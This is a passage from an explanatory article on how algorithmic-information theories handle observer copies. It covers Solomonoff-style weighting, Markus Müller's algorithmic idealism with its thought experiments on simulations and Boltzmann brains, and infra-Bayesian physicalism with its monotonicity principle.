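Fixed addresses reproduce SIA's answer, while numbering the runs gives something close to SSA's. The weights in the last row have the advantage that they add up to at most 1 even if there are infinitely many runs, so an infinite world doesn't automatically win the way it does under SIA, and a theory with a trillion times as many observers gains almost nothing.

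The drawback is that some copies count for far more than others. With the weights in the last row, a program that knew it was in the efficient world would be about 50% sure of being the first of the 1,000 runs. If every run bet on this at even odds, 999 would lose. More equal weights would reduce this problem but bring back the presumptuous philosopher problem.

One critic doubts that anybody knows what the universal distribution implies about observers. Nobody has identified the shortest programs that print a real observer's data. These programs may not split into a description of the world and a locator for the observer, since some bits could serve both purposes. Even if they do, the shortest locator might pick out points in space, causal structures, computers or something nobody has thought of. The wires get their extra weight only if locators point to individual atoms. The critic argues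 that a rough Bayesian calculation about a medical test is useful because it resembles the ideal one, whereas nobody has a rough version of the search for the shortest locator. One can admit ignorance and treat all copies in the same world as equally likely, but this doesn't help to compare worlds with different numbers of copies.

The choice of universal computer is another difficulty, because it can add a constant number of bits to a description. In ordinary prediction, data eventually outweigh those bits. But they can't when the copies being compared have all seen the same things, because every observation so far fits each copy equally well. Only 3.3 bits separate even odds from odds of ten to one, so changing the computer could easily turn one answer into the other.

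### Algorithmic idealism

Solomonoff assumed that some process produces the data, and asked how to predict it. The physicist Markus Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, starts from the observer instead and turns the prediction into a law of nature. His single postulate is that universal induction fixes the chances of what any observer sees next. An observer's state is a finite string of bits that contains all its memories and current observations, conscious or not. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, restates the idea as two postulates:

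- **Self states.** There is a set of patterns that one can be at any given moment. Everything there is to say about an agent at that moment, including what follows about its past and future, depends only on its pattern.
- **State change.** One state follows another at random, and the likelihood of each next state has an objective value, which is the value that a universal method of induction would give it.

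These chances are not anybody's beliefs. In one of Müller's examples, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of soon being in a state of falling, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

In the simplest version, the *bit model*, a state x always becomes either x0 or x1, and the chance that bit b comes next is Solomonoff's M(b | x). After n ones in a row, the chance of a zero is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is roughly 1/n, but it is larger when n has a short description, as a million does. Müller accepts only predictions that hold for every choice of universal computer. This removes the arbitrary choice, but the model then gives no exact probability for a single event, such as the next reading of a thermometer.

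The theory doesn't assume an external world, so it has to explain why we seem to live in one. Let μ be any computable process. Müller shows that, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances in M converge to those in μ. By the inequality behind Solomonoff's theorem, M gives any set of histories at least about 2^(−K(μ)) times its probability under μ. The histories on which M converges to μ have total probability 1 under μ, so they have probability at least about 2^(−K(μ)) under M.

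Once M has converged, the observer can treat its experience as the output of a program for μ, which starts in a simple state and follows fixed probabilistic laws. Müller identifies this useful fiction with what we call the external world, and its simple start with the Big Bang. If a process takes ten fewer bits to describe, its guaranteed minimum probability is about a thousand times as high, which would help to explain why the laws of physics look simple. But these minimums apply only to particular worlds, so the result alone doesn't show that an observer will probably end up in any simple world.

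Suppose Alice watches Bob, whose brain carries some state x. The laws of her world give probabilities for what will happen to the brain she sees, while the second postulate gives probabilities for what Bob will experience. Müller argues that the two agree if x contains enough information to infer the laws of Alice's world by induction. If it doesn't, they can differ, and Alice then sees what he calls a *probabilistic changeling*. She may see Bob's body do something that was very unlikely from Bob's point of view.

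### Copies and simulations under algorithmic idealism

In a 2026 talk also titled *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller focuses on *private experiments*, whose results only a participant can observe. Suppose a company scans dying patients, destroys their bodies and runs simulations of them. Each simulation will report that it has just woken up from its deathbed. It would report this whether the patient had woken up or had died and left behind a copy with the same memories, so interviewing a thousand simulations wouldn't show which had happened.

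The talk draws on a 2026 paper by Müller and Caroline Jones about *Restriction A*, their term for the claim that, for some experiments, physical theories do not or cannot give joint predictions for what all the participants will observe. In one thought experiment, a machine in a closed laboratory duplicates a woman, Freya. Wigner, who is outside, asks which side of the room she is on, and the machine destroys whichever copy answers more slowly. Wigner hears one answer and finds one Freya. But he could not have assigned a probability to "Freya is on the right" beforehand unless somebody had settled which copy "Freya" referred to.

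A physicalist can reply that physics predicts what the scanner and the computer will do, that there is no further fact to predict, and that the patient's question about waking up is not a real question. Müller finds this absurd, since the patient can undergo the procedure and some experience will or won't follow. He accepts Restriction A for groups of observers, who needn't share a single world in his theory, but he thinks a complete theory should give each observer its own predictions.

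His theory gives those predictions without counting copies. For example, *Boltzmann brains* would form by chance in a large enough universe, with false memories of an ordinary life. A cosmological theory might imply that there are 10^100 times as many of them as ordinary brains. If you counted copies, you would then expect to be one and to see something very strange soon. Müller answers that you are a state, not one of the brains that carry it. Because that state is full of regularities, and induction extends them, you will most likely go on seeing an ordinary planet. Similarly, all the runs in the energy illustration start in the same state, so the number of runs in each world does not by itself affect the predictions.

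He gives the same answer to the argument that we probably live in a simulation because simulated people outnumber others. Your expectations should again depend on what induction predicts from your present state. He also claims that switching off an isolated simulation leaves its inhabitants essentially unaffected. Their states still have successors, and the simulated world remains the best explanation of those states, so they go on experiencing it. If the operator instead places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside an inhabitant's house, the figure on the screen will soon look astonished. But that figure is a changeling, and the inhabitant will probably go on experiencing a world without the rabbit.

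Nobody outside the simulation could check these claims. Müller hopes that success in ordinary physics will support the theory indirectly. But where physics is computable, the theory agrees with it in the long run by construction, so this agreement is no reason to prefer the theory to the ordinary view. Deriving something that physicists now have to assume would be better evidence. Müller claimed in 2019 to have recovered some basic features of quantum theory, but in 2025 he still listed the connection with quantum theory as an open problem.

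The other open problem is memory. In the bit model a state can only grow, so an observer never forgets anything. This rules out another of the talk's thought experiments, in which the two copies of Freya wake in a blue room and a green room, lose their memories of the rooms and merge into one person again. It also means every state has a successor, so an observer's experience never ends. Müller is working on a version that allows forgetting.

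### Physics that runs programs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* starts from the physical world and tries to determine which programs it runs. A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the state s of the physical world and a list y that gives the output of every program under consideration. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the belief is a set of probability distributions over pairs (y, s) instead of a single distribution, and that the agent judges its options by the worst distribution in the set. This allows the agent to have no opinion at all about what a program outputs.

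The theory then adds a third item, a set α of lists that includes y and whose members are physically indistinguishable from y. A program counts as running if every list in α gives it the same output. To test whether a set α is allowed, the theory replaces each list with another according to some rule and discards the cases where the new list falls outside α. Whatever the rule, the remaining cases must still be compatible with the hypothesis. This means that any list in α can be swapped in without contradicting the hypothesis's claims about physics.

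Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world is a single lamp. The agent has no opinion about the output, but believes the following about the lamp:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shared by both rows | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The shared part adds up to 0.3, so with probability 0.3 the lamp may behave the same way whatever the program outputs. The other 0.7 depends on the output, so the program runs with a probability of at least 0.7. This minimum would be 1 if the lamp always copied the output and 0 if it ignored the output. The probability has no upper bound below 1, because a closer look at the lamp might reveal details that depend on the program.

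This definition excludes the object whose states someone relabels, since its behaviour doesn't depend on the program's output. If a run warms the processor equally whatever it outputs, the thermometer reading alone doesn't establish that the program ran, but a record of the output in the processor's memory does. A hypothesis can still include heat and delay as part of the physical state, but they don't define what running a program is.

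The theory doesn't need extra bits to locate the agent either. The agent identifies itself with its own code, wherever that code runs, and identical runs count once. In the energy illustration, both worlds run the program on the same input, so each keeps its weight of 1/2. Worlds that never run the agent's code have little influence on its decisions, because nothing in them depends on what it chooses.

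Whether a program counts as running still depends on what the agent believes. If the agent's hypothesis leaves no doubt about a program's output, all the lists in α agree on that output, and the program counts as running whatever the physical world is like. An agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4 has to conclude that every universe computes this sum. The theory's developers suggest that agents who know each other to be rational might come to agree about which programs run, but they haven't proved this.

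### Why running more programs can never be worse

The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Suppose an agent has no lasting memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It would rather have no experience at all than be in the red room, so it tries to assign a loss of 8 to being only in the red room and a loss of 5 to having neither experience.

The theory doesn't allow this. It sets a minimum on what the world runs but no maximum, so if the evidence doesn't show that either experience occurs, the red one might still be occurring in some unnoticed detail. The agent judges by the worst case, so it has to give "neither" a loss of at least 8. In general, the *monotonicity principle* says that the loss can never go up when the world runs more programs and everything else stays the same.

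For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst outcome, and an additional copy of itself can never make things worse, however miserable the copy is. In the developers' formula for such an agent, the loss depends only on the copy that is best off. An agent that cares about more than its own experiences would have to regard the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome. Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so the theory seems unable to describe their preferences.

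The developers have considered several replies. People may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution did not require it. An agent can never be certain that death is the end, and a small probability of an afterlife could make death better than the worst outcome. The formalism may be wrong, although the simplest way to remove the principle would break another useful property, that a more detailed description of the physical world never makes the agent less certain about which programs run. The last reply is to accept the principle and its consequences. A year after publishing the theory, one of its developers still considered this the strongest objection to it, but they now think there may be ways to avoid the principle.
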